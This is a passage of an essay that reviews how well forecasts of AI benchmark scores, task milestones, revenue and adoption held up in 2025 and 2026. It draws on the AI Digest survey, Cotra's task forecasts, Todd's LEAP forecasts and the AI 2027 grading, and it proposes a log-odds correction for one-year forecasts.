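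The best published score on Cybench rose about twice as much as the forecasters expected. Few of those who explained their answers had extended the existing trend. Many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would bring more scrutiny. Since the question was about published scores, they were forecasting developers' behavior as well as the models' ability.

Models can do many OSWorld tasks without using the graphical interface, but forecasters who expected slow progress on the benchmark thought that the tasks required a model to interpret what was on the screen. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of that year aren't fully comparable.

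Respondents could add 80% intervals, and Epoch AI counted how many contained the result.

| Question | Intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Public concern about AI | 111 | 73.0% |
| AI companies' revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly as intended. Carlini's respondents cannot do nearly this well on their programming question. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave an interval, though, and those who did may have thought harder about their uncertainty. The forecasts also looked only a year ahead. The 684 intervals involve only five results, so a different outcome on one or two benchmarks could have changed the overall percentage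 substantially. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, and the published coverage may reflect the lower figure.

The worst forecast was for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters a starting value of $4.7 billion, based partly on figures from August 2024, but the true value at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If they had applied the same growth to the right starting value, they would have predicted about $22 billion, so the outdated number accounts for less than half of the error.

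The respondents weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted higher scores on FrontierMath than the other half did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the benchmarks as a whole.

### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. Her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark, and she predicted $17 billion in revenue. For 2026 she added forecasts about whole tasks, which she published on Planned Obsolescence in January. In each of five areas, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed how the forecasts were turning out there in August 2026.

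| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not done |
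| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |

Cotra gave five tasks an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and another five a 20% chance, so if she was calibrated, the expected total is five. By August, three or four were done, with more than four months left. Even if the tasks were independent, a calibrated forecaster could easily end up with three or seven, so we can't tell from the count whether her odds were too low.

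Cotra judged from the timing of milestones that they were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead. The Olympiad is weaker evidence of that lead than the research, because it took place in July and AI could hardly have met that forecast in December. In research, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August, and Cotra had given them only a 20% chance of producing a publishable paper. She called the result of that forecast ambiguous because several people doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper without help.

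The logistics forecast was roughly on track. Cotra thought AI could handle every part of planning a child's party, but she had no clear example of a system organizing one from start to finish. Errors adding up over many steps could explain the gap. If a party takes 30 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets them all right only 21% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 74%. A system might also be able to do the job today, but cost more to set up than anyone wants to spend on a child's party. Cotra was more confident about the wedding, where she expected weaknesses in reliability and judgment to matter a great deal.

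### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by himself and others. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly make forecasts about AI. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd's forecast, the AI Digest respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, so who made the forecast mattered as much as how hard the question was.

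| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

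Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. The first is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. The second is that he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% looks as small as one from 10% to 12%, but in log-odds it is almost as large as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.7 versus 0.8).

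The biggest misses were again in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, but he writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

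Company leaders were the main group Todd found too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, also overestimated the pace of progress, which it expected to be very rapid. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified again rose more slowly than expected, reaching 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, though most other measures were behind.

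### Where forecasts have been too low

The table groups the main results by the kind of question. The entries for 2026 are provisional.

| Kind of question | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | MATH, MMLU, Cybench, OSWorld; FrontierMath for 2026 | RE-Bench; FrontierMath for 2025 | SWE-bench Verified; altered pictures |
| Task demonstrations | Olympiad gold; open mathematical problems; Pokémon | Four-minute film | Angry Birds; robotics |
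| Dependable everyday use | | Organizing a party or a wedding | |
| Adoption and effects | Revenue; share of work done with AI | Little effect on GDP and employment | Public concern about AI |

Adoption covers very different quantities. Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Revenue can therefore grow much faster than expected without a similar change in public opinion or economic output.

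The row on dependable use has the least evidence, only two tasks that Cotra judged from public examples before the deadline. Recognizing altered pictures could also belong there, but that was a laboratory test from 2022. Forecasters have clearly underestimated AI progress in mathematics and revenue, and have done so less consistently on other benchmarks. None of the records includes a forecast of how often a system would do the same everyday job without an error, so they don't show whether forecasters underestimate reliability too.

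The way people choose and score questions explains some of the pattern. Todd and Cotra reviewed forecasts for the end of 2026 before the year was over, and although a system can beat a forecast early, nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline passes. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high. Cotra also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

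Benchmark questions usually ask for the best score by any model. That score can't fall unless someone changes the test, and any of many developers can raise it. The free version of ChatGPT, however, can get worse, as the Princeton experiment on false citations showed. Forecasters' tendency to underestimate the best score therefore doesn't imply that they will also underestimate how well one company's product will do.

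But selection can't explain all the misses. Steinhardt, the tournament's organizers and AI Digest all fixed their questions before anyone knew the answers, and forecasters answering the first two sets still badly underestimated MATH. The prominence of mathematics matters more. MATH, FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the open problems account for most of the dramatic misses, and they all have answers that a computer or an expert can check. In the two tables with log-odds, the average miss is +0.43 across all eight benchmarks and +0.21 without MATH.

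### A correction for forecasts one year ahead

Those eight benchmark forecasts are a small sample, but they are a usable guide to how far a group's median forecast is likely to be off after about a year. The average miss of 0.43 has a standard error of 0.27, so it could be due to chance. Correcting for it anyway would mean adding about 0.4 to the log-odds of a forecast, which turns 90% into 93% and 50% into 60%.

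The uncertainty matters more than this shift. The eight misses range from −0.5 to +1.9. If the next miss is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among them, it has a 7 in 9 chance of falling within that range. The range is therefore a rough 80% interval that doesn't assume a bell curve.

| Forecast | Corrected forecast | Rough 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 37% to 87% |
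| 80% | 86% | 70% to 97% |
| 90% | 93% | 84% to 98% |

In the last row, the system could be getting as many as one answer in six wrong or as few as one in 64. Even this interval may be too narrow at the top. Benchmarks in the same year tend to rise together, so the eight misses contain less information than eight independent ones would. Todd's FrontierMath forecast had already missed by 3.5 with more than three months left. That was one person's forecast, but LEAP's typical forecast was even lower.

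Forecasters can avoid some errors without statistical correction by finding the latest result before extending a trend and updating the forecast when a new model comes out. The revenue forecasters used an old starting value, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% during the survey. Todd's mistake also suggests giving more weight to the recent pace than to a long-run average, if the recent trend has more than a couple of data points.

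The upward shift applies only to the best published score on a benchmark. These records are no reason to raise the forecast for a particular product, or for the share of jobs a system completes without an error, but they are a reason to keep the interval at least as wide.
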